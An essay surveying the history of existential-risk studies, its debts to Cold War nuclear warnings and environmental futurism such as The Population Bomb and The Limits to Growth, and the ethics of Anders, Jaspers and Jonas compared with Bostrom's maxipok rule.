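# What existential-risk studies took from Cold War and environmental futurism, and what it left out

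## Existential-risk studies and the two traditions of warning before it

Existential-risk studies is the academic study of how humanity might go extinct, or survive but lose its prospects for good. Its researchers treat nuclear war, engineered pandemics, artificial intelligence, climate change, asteroid impacts and many other dangers as one subject. The field took shape after 2000. By then scientists had been warning the public of man-made catastrophe for half a century, in two largely separate traditions, one about nuclear weapons and the other about population, resources and pollution.

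The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the field's central term, existential risk, which he defined in 2002 as a risk whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Because the loss must be permanent, a collapse that killed half of humanity would fall outside the definition if the survivors rebuilt within a few centuries, while a world tyranny that never ended could fall inside it without killing everyone. Global catastrophic risk is a wider term for serious harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity could recover, and scholars set different thresholds for it. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, list several versions, including one that requires the deaths of about a tenth of the world's population or damage on a similar scale. The Second World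 War, which killed roughly 3 percent, would not meet that threshold.

Beard and Torres date the field from the paper in which Bostrom gave that definition, though they credit earlier writers too. In 1996 the philosopher John Leslie published *The End of the World*, which includes a long defence of the "doomsday argument". This argument infers from the number of people born so far that humanity probably has less time left than we suppose. In *Our Final Century* (2003), the cosmologist Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, put civilisation's chance of surviving the century at no better than 50%. Beard and Torres think the number has little scientific value but grant that it drew attention. In 2004 Richard Posner, a US federal judge, tried to apply cost-benefit analysis to the subject in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and,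 with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković, edited the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk dates from 2012.

Beard and Torres sort the field's work into three overlapping "waves", each a set of definitions, values and methods. Many scholars have moved between them. The transhumanist wave began with Bostrom's paper. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the biological limits of the human species. For transhumanists, the great loss in an existential catastrophe is the posthuman future that never arrives. They combined this view with total utilitarianism, which adds up well-being over everyone who ever lives, so that extinction means the loss of an astronomical number of future lives as well as the present ones. Their method was close to that of the scientists who came before them. They took one hazard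 at a time and traced the path from cause to catastrophe.

The longtermist wave grew after 2009 out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. Its adherents brought a great deal of funding and a reliance on expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In 2015 two of them, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, proposed redefining an existential risk as an event that destroys a large fraction of expected value.

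Researchers in the systems wave, whose early examples date from about 2014, gave up the hazard-by-hazard approach. They ask how vulnerable and exposed societies are, they share no single ethical theory, and many of them prefer the term global catastrophic risk. One of them, Karin Kuhlemann, complained that the field had favoured "sexy" risks, which are sudden, technological and easy to assign to a discipline, over slow and messy ones such as topsoil loss and overpopulation. This work brings the older environmental worries back into the field. Torres has contributed to the systems wave as well as written its history, so the chapter's warmer treatment of that work should be read with a little caution.

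### The nuclear tradition

The first nuclear warnings came from people who had built the bomb. Scientists from the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago in 1945, and its cover in 1947 carried the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for catastrophe. Beard and Bronson (2023) trace the clock's settings in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*: seven minutes to midnight at the start, three after the first Soviet test in 1949, two after the hydrogen bomb, seventeen in 1991 as the Cold War ended, and ninety seconds in early 2023. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists issued a manifesto saying that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". It did not predict when such a war would come, since the weapons existed and a few governments could use them on any day. The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences,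 where scientists from both blocs did groundwork for the test-ban and non-proliferation treaties. The strategist Herman Kahn and others wrote scenarios of nuclear war for planners. In the 1980s the prospect of "nuclear winter", a cooling caused by soot from burning cities, brought the nuclear and environmental traditions together for a while.

### The population bomb

Environmental warnings started from trends. In two bestsellers of 1948, William Vogt and Fairfield Osborn warned of soil erosion and population growth. Beard and Torres find both books full of racial prejudice and concern for the survival of "the West". In *Silent Spring* (1962), Rachel Carson used better science and identified a specific cause of harm, pesticides such as DDT. But this tradition is mostly remembered for environmental futurism, the forecasts of the late 1960s and 1970s about population, food, resources and pollution.

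In an earlier and purer example of the method, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola in 1960 to the past growth of world population. Unlike exponential growth, which has a constant percentage rate, hyperbolic growth has a rate that rises with the number of people, so each doubling takes half as long as the last and the curve reaches infinity on a finite date. That date was Friday 13 November 2026, as *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) noted a month beforehand. The day passed with about 8.3 billion people alive, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). An infinite population is impossible, so growth had to depart from the curve at some point, and it did within a decade, when the growth rate peaked and began to fall.

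*The Population Bomb* (1968), by the biologists Paul and Anne Ehrlich, opens by declaring the battle to feed humanity over. In the 1970s, they wrote, hundreds of millions of people would starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. With 3.5 billion people then alive, 350 million deaths would have met the one-in-ten threshold for a global catastrophe. But the Ehrlichs were forecasting mass death, from which humanity might well have recovered, rather than extinction.

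The Ehrlichs' prediction did not come true. Famines struck Bangladesh in 1974, Cambodia later in the decade and Ethiopia in the 1980s, but the usual estimates for the 1970s are a few million deaths worldwide, on the order of a hundredth of what the Ehrlichs predicted. *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*, a hostile obituary in Reason, gives the rest of the record. World population rose from 3.5 billion to 8.3 billion. The death rate fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023. Life expectancy at birth, a fairer measure because it does not depend on how young a population is, rose from 57 years to 73. The share of undernourished people in developing countries fell from 37 percent around 1970 to 8.2 percent in 2024, though the 2024 figure appears to be the UN's estimate for the whole world, including rich countries, so the real fall was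 probably somewhat smaller. Fertility is now below the replacement rate of 2.1 births per woman in more than half of all countries, and the UN expects population to peak at just over 10 billion around 2080.

Kovarik (2026), in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, attributes the failure largely to the Green Revolution, the campaign that brought high-yield wheat and rice, pesticides and farm machinery to poorer countries. In his Nobel lecture, Norman Borlaug, one of its leaders, agreed with Ehrlich that the campaign had only bought time and that population control was still essential. Ehrlich's defenders have cited this ever since. The point is reasonable about the long run, but the book was still wrong, because the Ehrlichs had ruled out that any crash programme would work, and one did. Their forecast also specified a decade and had no conditions attached. Ehrlich never really retracted it, and in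 2009 he said the book had been "way too optimistic", with climate change and toxic pollution in mind. He died on 13 March 2026, aged 93 (Stanford University, *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died*, 2026).

### The Limits to Growth

The other famous text of environmental futurism is *The Limits to Growth*, a short book for general readers by Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972). It came from a study of the world's growth as a single system, which the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, industrialists and officials that first met in 1968, commissioned from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team's technique came from the MIT engineer Jay Forrester, who simulated organisations with coupled equations that include delays. Holme and Tsvetkova (2025), in *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, trace the technique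 to the management of military operations, so the environmental tradition also has some Cold War roots.

The team's model, World3, simulates the years from 1900 to 2100. It tracks population, industrial capital, farming, non-renewable resources and pollution for the world as a whole, not by country. Two loops drive growth. More people have more children, and more factories produce more output, some of which becomes new factories. Other loops limit it. Less food per person raises the death rate, lower-grade ores need more capital to extract, and pollution shortens lives and cuts harvests. Many of these effects are delayed. A newborn cannot have children for about fifteen years, and some carcinogens take up to twenty to do visible harm. Meadows and colleagues compare these delays to a driver's slow reactions, which are harmless at low speed but disastrous if the driver keeps accelerating.

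The "standard run" in *The Limits to Growth* assumes no great change in how the world works. Its curves follow history reasonably well up to 1970, when 95 percent of the resources of 1900 remain. Then the stock shrinks fast. Industry has to put more and more of its capital into extracting resources, until new investment no longer covers wear and tear. The industrial base collapses and takes farming and services with it. Population keeps rising for a while because of delays in the system, then falls when lack of food and medical care raises the death rate.

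The modellers then loosened the limits one by one. Doubling the resources led to a crash from pollution, as did assuming that nuclear power and recycling cut the new resources needed per unit of output to a quarter. When they also cut pollution to a quarter, food ran short. When they doubled crop yields as well, industry grew so much that pollution again caused the crash. Replacing the higher yields with perfect birth control delayed a food crisis by about twenty years. With every remedy at once, growth still ended before 2100. The crash went away only when the modellers had people deliberately level off both population and capital.

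*The Limits to Growth* gave few dates. Its graphs had no vertical scales and only a vague time axis, and the text said that "the exact timing of these events is not meaningful". It compared the exercise to throwing a ball in the air, where anyone can say that the ball will rise and fall, but saying when and where it will land takes much better data. It also insisted that no run was a prediction. Its headline conclusion was nevertheless a conditional forecast that, if present trends continued unchanged, the limits would arrive "within the next one hundred years", most probably followed by a sudden decline in population and industry. At one point it said that growth would "certainly" stop by then. As Turner (2008) pointed out, the book did not foretell collapse by 2000. Its deadline is 2072, so nobody can yet say that its main claim has failed.

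### The arithmetic of running out

The weakest part of the book is a table of minerals. For each one Meadows and colleagues took the known reserves and divided them by current yearly use, which gives a "static" life of *s* years. But use was growing. If it starts at *c* tons a year and grows exponentially at rate *r*, total use after *T* years is *c*(e^(*rT*) − 1)/*r*. The reserve is *cs* tons. Setting the two equal and solving for *T* gives

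*T* = ln(1 + *rs*) / *r*

Chromium reserves were 775 million tons and yearly use was 1.85 million tons, so the reserves would last about 420 years at a constant rate of use (the static life, *s*). But use was growing at 2.6 percent a year (*r*), and with that growth the reserves would last ln(*rs* + 1)/*r* years, or about 95. Five times the reserves would last only 154 years. In general, multiplying a reserve by *k* adds at most ln(*k*)/*r* years, which is why no single discovery seems to help much.

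| Resource | Years at constant use | Years at growing use | Years at growing use, five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 420 | 95 | 154 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Zinc | 23 | 18 | 50 |
| Gold | 11 | 9 | 29 |

The formula is correct, but the assumption of a fixed reserve failed. Counting from 1970, copper should have run out in 1991, or in 2018 with five times the reserves, and petroleum in 1990 or 2020. The world still produces both. Use grew more slowly than the table assumes, but that does not explain the error. Even in the column for constant use, copper would have run out by 2006 and petroleum by 2001, and use of both rose in those years. "Known reserves" are only the deposits that companies have found and can mine at a profit with present methods and prices, not everything in the Earth's crust. When these reserves run low, companies explore,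 prices rise and poorer ores become worth mining.

Meadows and colleagues knew that the table was crude. They ran a fuller model of chromium, with rising costs, better mining technology and substitution by other metals, and estimated that supplies would last 125 years, or 145 with double the reserves. World3 started from a 250-year supply of all resources at 1970 rates of use, which they considered generous. If use grows 4 percent a year, a 250-year supply lasts about 60 years and a 500-year supply lasts 76. Larger reserves raise the limit without removing it, and the same is true of more farmland, higher crop yields and a greater capacity to absorb pollution.

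In all these runs the remedies come as single steps (resources doubled, pollution divided by four), while demand compounds every year. If the chromium needed per unit of demand also fell every year, slightly faster than demand grew, yearly use would shrink at some rate *n*, and total use for all time would be finite, at *c*/*n*. The 1970 reserves would then last forever if *n* were at least 1/420, or about 0.24 percent a year. Whether a resource runs out can thus depend on a small difference between two growth rates, and the table includes only one of them. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026), a political-science preprint, makes a related criticism of World3 as a whole, arguing that its design ranks the possible futures in advance, so that every path with continued growth, capitalist or socialist, ends in collapse.

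### Checks against the data

The newest and least substantial test is Berndt Warm's January 2026 blog post, *A New Calculation of Global Trends*, which plots world motor-vehicle production over a recent World3 curve for industrial output. The curve slumps markedly by 2025, while the production figures do not. Vehicles are only one industry, but the mismatch concerns the model's sharpest near-term claim.

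The curve comes from *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023). They used an algorithm to adjust 35 parameters in the 2005 version of World3 until its output best fit some fifty years of data on eight quantities, including population, food and industrial production. Their measure of error fell by 18 percent compared with the standard run. The recalibrated model still overshoots, then collapses from resource depletion between 2024 and 2030. Nearly three of those seven years have passed without a collapse, and Nebel and colleagues warn against relying on the timing.

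Other details in their tables are reasons for caution. The best-fitting share of the population in the labour force is 1.02, or 102 per cent, which suggests that the algorithm fitted curves with little to keep the parameters realistic. The fit improved for industry, pollution and services but got worse for food, resources and human welfare. Fossil-fuel consumption stands in for non-renewable resources, but it measures how fast people use a resource, and nobody has measured how much is left, which is the quantity that brings about the collapse.

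Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, compared ten data series with four scenarios from the 2005 model. The closest matches were the run with doubled resources, in which pollution causes the collapse, and one with very rapid technological progress, in which the declines come late and are milder. Turner had earlier compared the 1972 version with data for 1970 to 2000 and found that the standard run fitted well, and he found the same again in 2012. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the scenarios lie close together until growth stops (Nebel and colleagues report total errors of 0.33 for the standard run and 0.35 for the one with doubled resources), and data from the years of growth can hardly distinguish them. The checks show that World3 describes the late twentieth century tolerably well, but not whether it is right about what comes after the peak, where the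 modellers themselves say its validity ends.

An older objection is to the method, which the economist William Nordhaus attacked in 1973 as measurement without data. Forrester had already made the case for such models in a 1971 paper. As Recht (2026) retells his argument in *Limits to Simulated Growth*, policymakers always rely on some model, usually a vague one in their heads, and a computer model at least makes its assumptions explicit, so people can inspect and adjust them. That is fair, and critics could find the assumption of a fixed reserve, for example, because someone had written it down.

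### Malthusians and cornucopians

Two labels from these quarrels recur throughout the later literature. "Malthusian" describes the view that population or consumption grows until it outruns what the Earth can supply. The term comes from the English economist Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population would always outstrip food. It is often an insult, because new crops and farming methods kept increasing the food supply faster than Malthus expected. "Cornucopian" describes the view that human ingenuity and markets keep overcoming scarcity, so that growth can continue. Its best-known champion was the economist Julian Simon, who bet Ehrlich in 1980 that a $1,000 basket of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten would be cheaper in real terms by 1990. The basket lost more than half its value, and Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07. Kovarik notes, however, that the metals' prices had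 risen in the decades before the bet and rose again in the 1990s.

Ehrlich and the physicist John Holdren had already written an equation that shows what the two sides disagree about. Impact equals population times affluence times technology, *I* = *P* × *A* × *T*, where *T* is the impact of each unit of consumption. When quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add, so impact rises unless *T* falls at least as fast as *P* and *A* together rise. Malthusians doubt that *T* can fall that fast for long. Cornucopians expect it to, because scarcity raises prices and high prices reward whoever finds a substitute.

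So far, the evidence on metals has favored the cornucopians. But their mechanism depends on prices, and for most of this period nobody paid to put carbon dioxide into the air. Meadows and colleagues reported in 1972 that its concentration was rising by about 0.2 percent a year, and hoped that nuclear power would end the rise before it measurably affected the climate. That did not happen, and Beard and Bronson count the passage among the book's more optimistic ones.

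## Anders, Jaspers and Jonas: German philosophers on technology that could end humanity

The forecasters of the 1960s and 1970s argued about whether and when a catastrophe would come. They seldom asked why it would be wrong for humanity to let itself die out, presumably because the answer seemed obvious. Three German philosophers worked on that question, first in relation to the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s and then to ecology and genetics in the 1970s. Günther Anders and Hans Jonas had studied under Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger, and as Jews they left Germany after Hitler took power in 1933. Karl Jaspers, about twenty years older, stayed, lost his chair at Heidelberg because his wife was Jewish, and after the war became one of the most widely heard philosophers in West Germany.

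### Anders and the limits of imagination

In 1956 Anders published the first volume of *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Man"). Its central idea is that people can now make things whose effects they cannot imagine, a gap he called the Promethean differential, after the Titan who gave humans fire. *Are We Creating a "World Without Us"?* (Grelz, 2025) retraces his argument that people in early civilisations dreamed of things they had no means of doing, but that ability has since overtaken imagination. Someone who orders the use of a bomb can know how many people it will kill and still fail to picture them. Anders thought that we could bomb hundreds of thousands of people but could not mourn them. Since conscience depends on some sense of what one is doing, he concluded that the gap disables it.

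Anders accused the politicians who controlled nuclear weapons, the "lords of the bomb", of "apocalypse-blindness", a failure to grasp that they were risking the end of humanity. He coined the word "annihilism", from nihilism and annihilation, for the attitude behind it.

Anders's remedy was a duty to train the moral imagination. People should stretch what they can picture and feel until it matches what they can do, and should face the fear that comes with it. He also rewrote Kant's categorical imperative for an age of machines to say that people should own only things whose built-in principle of action they could adopt as their own. A hydrogen bomb fails that test whatever its owner intends, because it can only destroy indiscriminately. Grelz quotes a later version, in which people should act on principles that could be those of the apparatus they belong to, and takes it for Anders's own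 advice. It reads more like a bitter description of what technical systems require of the people inside them, and Konrad Liessmann, a commentator she cites, understands Anders in roughly that way.

Psychologists have since found something like Anders's Promethean differential. In the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, described a study in which people offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The feeling behind these offers hardly changed with the number of birds. Existential-risk researchers usually respond by telling people to do the multiplication and act on the result, whatever they feel, whereas Anders wanted people to expand their capacity to feel.

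Anders's diagnosis has held up better than his cure. Vividly imagining a nuclear war doesn't show how likely it is, and Anders gives no way to settle a dispute between people who fear different things. He also left the task to individuals. He rejected rescue by a new authority because taking decisions out of people's hands would only widen the gap. That position is consistent, but few of his readers had any control over nuclear weapons.

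### Jaspers and political reason

Jaspers gave a radio lecture on the atomic bomb in 1956 and expanded it into a long book, *Die Atombombe und die Zukunft des Menschen*, in 1958. Like Anders, he wanted people to be afraid. He said in the lecture that a brave person lets the danger shake them to the core, and that watching the decline calmly until it buries you is not courage. But he expected the shock to make people reason, and reason to work through politics. The lecture lists five principles that states would have to uphold to reach world peace, whereas Anders offered rules for the conscience.

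Jaspers's book weighs the danger that nuclear war could end human life against the danger that totalitarian rule could end any life worth living. He would not rule out that free people might have to risk nuclear war to escape totalitarian rule. Existential-risk studies would later place both outcomes in one category. Twenty years after Jaspers's book, Jonas would rule out taking such a risk of extinction.

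Anders disliked both the lecture and the book. In 1958 letters to Hannah Arendt, his former wife and a former student of Jaspers, he wrote that the lecture lacked urgency and that its tone would move nobody. He thought the book read as if Jaspers had dictated it and never cut anything.

Grelz has good evidence that Anders influenced Jonas. The two met in Husserl's seminar in Freiburg in the 1920s and stayed friends for life. Before Jonas's *Philosophical Essays* came out in 1974, he wrote to Anders to apologise for coming too close to his arguments. Anders answered that he was proud of Jonas, not as a father is of his son but as a son is of his father. Grelz thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that Jaspers took the idea of world responsibility from Anders. Anders asked Arendt to show Jaspers an article of his on the bomb, but there is no evidence that she did, or that Jaspers ever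 read *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*. Jaspers had also written around 1930, before anyone had a bomb, of a technical apparatus annihilating one human being after another.

She concludes that Anders and Jonas rely on imagination and Jaspers on reason. This slightly oversimplifies Jonas, who wanted reason and imagination to work together and insisted that ethics must ultimately rest on reason.

### Jonas's argument

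Jonas gave the fullest argument of the three. *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas 1972), a talk he reused in the opening chapter of his main book, begins with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* in praise of human cleverness. Man ploughs the earth and nets the fish of the sea, but the earth never tires and the sea never empties. As long as people believed this, Jonas says, they saw no need to look after nature, and ethics had only to regulate how they treated those around them. "Love thy neighbor" concerns someone alive now and within reach. Nobody blamed a well-meaning person for the effects of an act generations later.

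Modern technology ended this arrangement. Its effects are global, cumulative and often irreversible, so each generation acts in conditions that earlier acts have changed and for which past experience is a poor guide. Knowing the consequences of our actions becomes a duty, but our ability to predict lags behind our ability to act. This is close to the gap Anders described, except that in his account imagination lags rather than foresight. Jonas concludes that ignorance of the ultimate effects is itself a reason for restraint.

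Jonas then asks whether existing moral theory can forbid the end of humanity, and tests the best-known candidate, Kant's rule that we should act only on a principle we could will everyone to follow without contradiction. But there is no contradiction in the idea that humanity might one day end, or that people now living might choose their own happiness even if it meant that no later people would exist. So Jonas proposes a new imperative, to act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". This rules out extinction, and the word "genuine" also rules out survival in a form that no longer deserves to be called human. The imperative applies mainly to governments, because no private person acts on the scale it concerns.

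In 1972 Jonas admitted that he was stuck on why anyone should accept a duty to keep humanity in existence. He thought modern science had given us new technological powers while dissolving the idea of an objective norm. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984), he looks for the missing foundation in metaphysics rather than religion. He argues that living things have purposes, and takes it as evident that a world with purposes is better than one without. He also holds that only humans can be responsible for anything. *The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo 2015) quotes his conclusion that the first thing for which we are responsible is the possibility of there being responsibility in the world. In his view, humanity must therefore go on existing, whether or not its record deserves it.

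Jonas's argument is weakest where it moves from the fact that living things have purposes to the claim that this is good. He knew this and called the claim an axiom. According to Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, he conceded in an endnote that it "exploits a spontaneous preference" for one of two logically possible views. The argument gives readers without that preference no reason to adopt his view. Coronel Tarancón (2023), in *La sabiduría del temor*, thinks that Jonas gets from facts to duties by returning to the religious idea of the sacred, which would rest the argument on a premise that even fewer readers share. But every theory of why extinction is bad has to start from some value, and many people at least share his.

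### The heuristics of fear

An imperative to protect genuine human life is of little use to people who cannot say what genuine human life is. Jonas therefore proposes what he calls the heuristics of fear, a method for finding out what we value by imagining its loss, which works because we recognise evils more easily than goods. Few people can define human dignity, but most readers of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* recoil from its drugged and contented citizens, and from that reaction they learn something about what they want to keep. For this purpose the imagined future need only be possible, since Jonas says that the moral principle discovered in this way does not depend on how certain the forecast was.

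In 1972 Jonas doubted that fear could do much. He wrote that it worked for dangers close enough to hit us but failed for distant ones, which matter most and usually have innocent beginnings. By 1979 he had concluded that we must work to feel fear of distant dangers, unlike the fear of violent death in Thomas Hobbes, which grips us without any effort. He argued that we have a duty to form an idea of the distant effects of what we do, and a further duty to cultivate the feeling that fits the idea. This is very close to Anders's training of the imagination, but Jonas explains more clearly what the training is for.

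When the stakes are this large and predictions this poor, Jonas gives "the prophecy of doom" priority over "the prophecy of bliss". He justifies this rule by limiting what people may gamble with beyond what is their own. A statesman may, in an extreme case, risk a nation's future to save it from something terrible, but not to make it greater. Nobody may risk "the existence or the essence of man as a whole", because future people cannot consent to the gamble and the duty that they should exist is unconditional.

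### Does the ban forbid too much?

Any large undertaking has some chance, however small, of setting off a chain of events that ends in human extinction, and so does abandoning it. If the ban is read literally, so that any chance above zero counts as a stake, it forbids every option and gives no guidance. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the same objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for ignoring a serious threat.

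Dinneen reports that scholars generally credit Jonas with the theoretical foundation of the precautionary principle, although he never used the term. But West German law on air pollution already contained the idea in 1974, five years before his book. The best-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, also differs from his. It says only that uncertainty should not delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage, and it forbids nothing in particular. Jonas's version concerns only humanity as a whole, and there he allows no trade-offs.

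There are two ways to make the ban workable. One is to apply it only when there is a serious scientific case that an act could end humanity. Jonas never says how strong that case must be, and his remark that mere possibilities are enough is about discovering principles. The other is to stress the word "stake", since people stake something in order to win something. If Jonas forbids only risking humanity for the sake of some improvement, then an act that carries a risk but removes a greater one does not break the rule. This reading fits the example of the statesman, and I think it is the better one on the merits. But it requires someone to compare probabilities to judge whether an act removes more risk than it adds, and Jonas introduced the rule because he did not trust anyone to do that.

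### Fear of not acting

A related difficulty is that doing without a technology can also end badly. In the 1960s a follower of Jonas could have set alarming forecasts about the Green Revolution's heavy use of fertiliser and dependence on a few crop varieties against the Ehrlichs' forecast of famine. Both were prophecies of doom, so the instruction to prefer doom to bliss would not have settled which to follow. Defence against asteroids raises a similar problem because it would need powerful rockets and possibly nuclear explosives.

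Jonas has a partial answer. He writes of a universal catastrophe "if we let things take their present course", so he treats carrying on as a choice to which fear also applies. But the present course he has in mind is one of growing production, consumption and population, and his remedy is self-limitation. He says much less about cases in which restraint is the dangerous choice. At the end of the book he admits to being one-sided and defends this with Aristotle's advice to lean away from the fault to which we are more prone. This makes the rule a corrective for an age too hopeful about technology, and by the same reasoning an age too fearful of it should lean towards hope.

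Whether fear motivates people is a separate, empirical question, and Coronel Tarancón cites studies with conflicting results. Some found that apocalyptic messages paralyse people, while another found that good news about carbon emissions did not motivate them either. Jonas asked for a sustained and educated fear, which an experiment with a single message can hardly test.

Jonas also wrote that a warning of doom is meant to prevent the doom, so it would be unjust to deride "alarmists" because things turned out less badly. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, uses this point to argue that calling the doomsayers one-sided overlooks the practical purpose of prediction. The defence holds when the warning helped prevent the disaster, but without that test it would excuse every false alarm. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain gases would damage the ozone layer, and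 governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out. The defence works much less well for *The Population Bomb*, because Indian farmers were already planting the new wheat when the book came out.

### The charge of eco-authoritarianism

Jonas is most criticised for the political chapters of his 1979 book. He had already complained in 1972 that representative government answers only to present interests, and that "the non-existent has no lobby". In the book he wonders whether a communist state could impose austerity better than a liberal, capitalist one. He considers a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights", and mass deception on the model of Plato's noble lie. The political scientist Kerry Whiteside objected that Jonas had compared real democracies with an idealised communism, and that his premises lead to rule by ecological experts.

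Dinneen ingeniously defends Jonas by reading the tyranny as an exercise in the heuristics of fear, in which Jonas describes what will become necessary if we fail to restrain ourselves so that we will restrain ourselves in time. Dinneen also points out that Jonas discusses the failings of actual communist states, and that he hoped the truth might inspire people without any lie. This has some merit, but I doubt that it covers everything. "I believe that the solution lies in this direction", Jonas wrote of restraint, "freely if possible, compelled if necessary", which sounds sincere. A reading that treats every illiberal passage as a warning against itself would also be hard to refute from the text.

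Jonas's ethics does not require tyranny. His imperative leads there only if one also assumes that democracies cannot limit their own consumption, that time is short, and that an autocrat would have the right insights and keep his good intentions. The last assumption is the least believable, and Dinneen himself asks whether history contains a single such regime. The imperative even counts against tyranny, because it protects the essence of humanity as well as its existence. In 1972 Jonas condemned the use of drugs or brain implants to make people manageable, arguing that this replaces responsible persons with programmed behaviour. Much the same objection would apply to a state that used compulsion and lies for good ends.

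Still, the temptation has a source in the theory. If a duty is unconditional and the people it protects cannot vote, any majority that opposes it starts to look like an obstacle. There are other ways to make up for future generations' lack of a lobby. Hungary created an ombudsman for future generations in 2008 and Wales a commissioner in 2015, with powers to investigate and advise but not to issue orders.

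### Jonas and the maxipok rule

Bostrom's counterpart to Jonas's imperative is maxipok, or "maximise the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is one without an existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb, since there are other moral aims besides preventing catastrophe. He also distinguished it from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. Since no option removes every chance of extinction, the worst result is always extinction, and under maximin we should pick whatever would be most enjoyable if we were doomed. Jonas's preference for the bad prognosis resembles maximin, and anyone who applied it mechanically would reach the same absurd conclusion.

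A hypothetical example shows where Jonas and Bostrom differ. Suppose that humanity faces a 5 percent risk of extinction from an existing danger, and that a new technology would cut this to 2 percent while adding an independent 1 percent risk of its own. The technology would raise the chance of survival from 95 percent to about 97 percent (0.98 × 0.99). Bostrom's maxipok rule therefore favors building it. Jonas's ban forbids it if read strictly, but allows it if read as forbidding only gambles for gain. Now suppose that the technology does not reduce the existing danger, adds the same 1 percent risk, and makes everyone rich. The chance of survival falls to about 94 percent, and both Jonas's ban and maxipok rule it out.

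So far Jonas and Bostrom disagree less than their tones suggest. But if humanity gave up the technology for good, avoided every disaster, and lived on Earth at roughly its present level for a million years, Jonas would consider the duty fulfilled. Bostrom would class the same outcome as an existential catastrophe, because people would have closed off most of what their descendants could have become. Jonas regarded plans to abolish ageing or redesign the species as threats to the thing worth saving. He argued in 1972 that a world without death would need almost no births and so would lose the people who see everything for the first time.

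Bostrom and Jonas disagree because they give different reasons why survival matters. In Bostrom's argument, the stakes grow with the number of future lives, which might be trillions, or far more if technology opens up space. The duty Jonas describes does not grow with that number. He says that humanity ought to continue even with "a persistent preponderance of unhappiness over happiness", which no utilitarian could accept. His position therefore avoids an objection that troubles Bostrom's, that a huge future might hold more misery than joy. But it gives no way to judge whether ten billion people are better than ten million, and it would require people to prolong a series of miserable lives on the basis of an axiom.

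Bostrom and Jonas also differ on what should be protected. Bostrom's definition covers Earth-originating intelligent life, which could include machines or posthumans (beings whose capacities far exceed ours). Jonas was concerned with mankind, and he was open to the idea that the rest of the living world has a claim on us for its own sake.

### Did the founders read them?

Jonas's imperative resembles maxipok, but this does not show that Bostrom took anything from Jonas. Two people who start from the possibility of human extinction may both put survival first without having read each other. In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, Schuster and Woods (2021) discuss Bostrom and his colleagues at length and Jonas with admiration, but they do not report that Bostrom or his colleagues drew on Jonas. They say they have found no interview or essay in which anyone in the field discusses what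 "existential" means.

The founders' remarks about their predecessors support the same conclusion. Hecker (2018), in *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, a Cambridge doctoral dissertation, quotes Bostrom's remark in 2009 that recent years had produced three serious books and one major paper on the subject. The books were presumably those of Leslie, Rees and Posner. Bostrom was speaking only of recent work, but Rees claimed as late as 2017 that only a small community of serious thinkers had addressed existential risks. Hecker thinks such statements make sense only within the field's own practical terms. In the decades after the war, Anders, Arendt and Heidegger had all written about technology as a threat to human existence.

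Schuster and Woods call the neglect of existential philosophy "more than a missed opportunity". Their complaint about the word "existential" is not very strong. In "existential risk" it means that something's existence is at stake, as in "existential threat", and a field need not discuss Kierkegaard and Heidegger because it uses the adjective. Their argument about Jonas is better. They read his 1979 book as a critique of transhumanism in advance. On their account, he shows that we owe future people a world in which they can live and be responsible, but do not owe them perfection. They disagree with him about the time horizon, finding "all future time" too long for politics and suggesting something more like a hundred thousand years. Writing for CAPAS, Heidelberg's centre for apocalyptic and post-apocalyptic studies, Schuster also grants that Bostrom was right to call for urgent study of these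 risks.

Hecker complains that existential-risk scholars treat the future as a technical problem of optimisation and never examine what technology does to human agency and value. He argues that they want to save humanity by a logic that cannot make sense of the concept of humanity. He does not think Heidegger would have helped, because Heidegger saw concern for the survival of the species as another expression of the will to mastery, so that acting on it could only make things worse. Hecker calls this an impasse and therefore turns from Heidegger to Arendt and Anders. Heidegger's view may also explain why people who wanted to reduce risks had little use for him. The neglect of Jonas is harder to explain, since he taught in New York, gave his 1972 talk in English and addressed his imperative to governments.

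## Putting a probability on man-made catastrophe, from the atomic bomb to particle colliders

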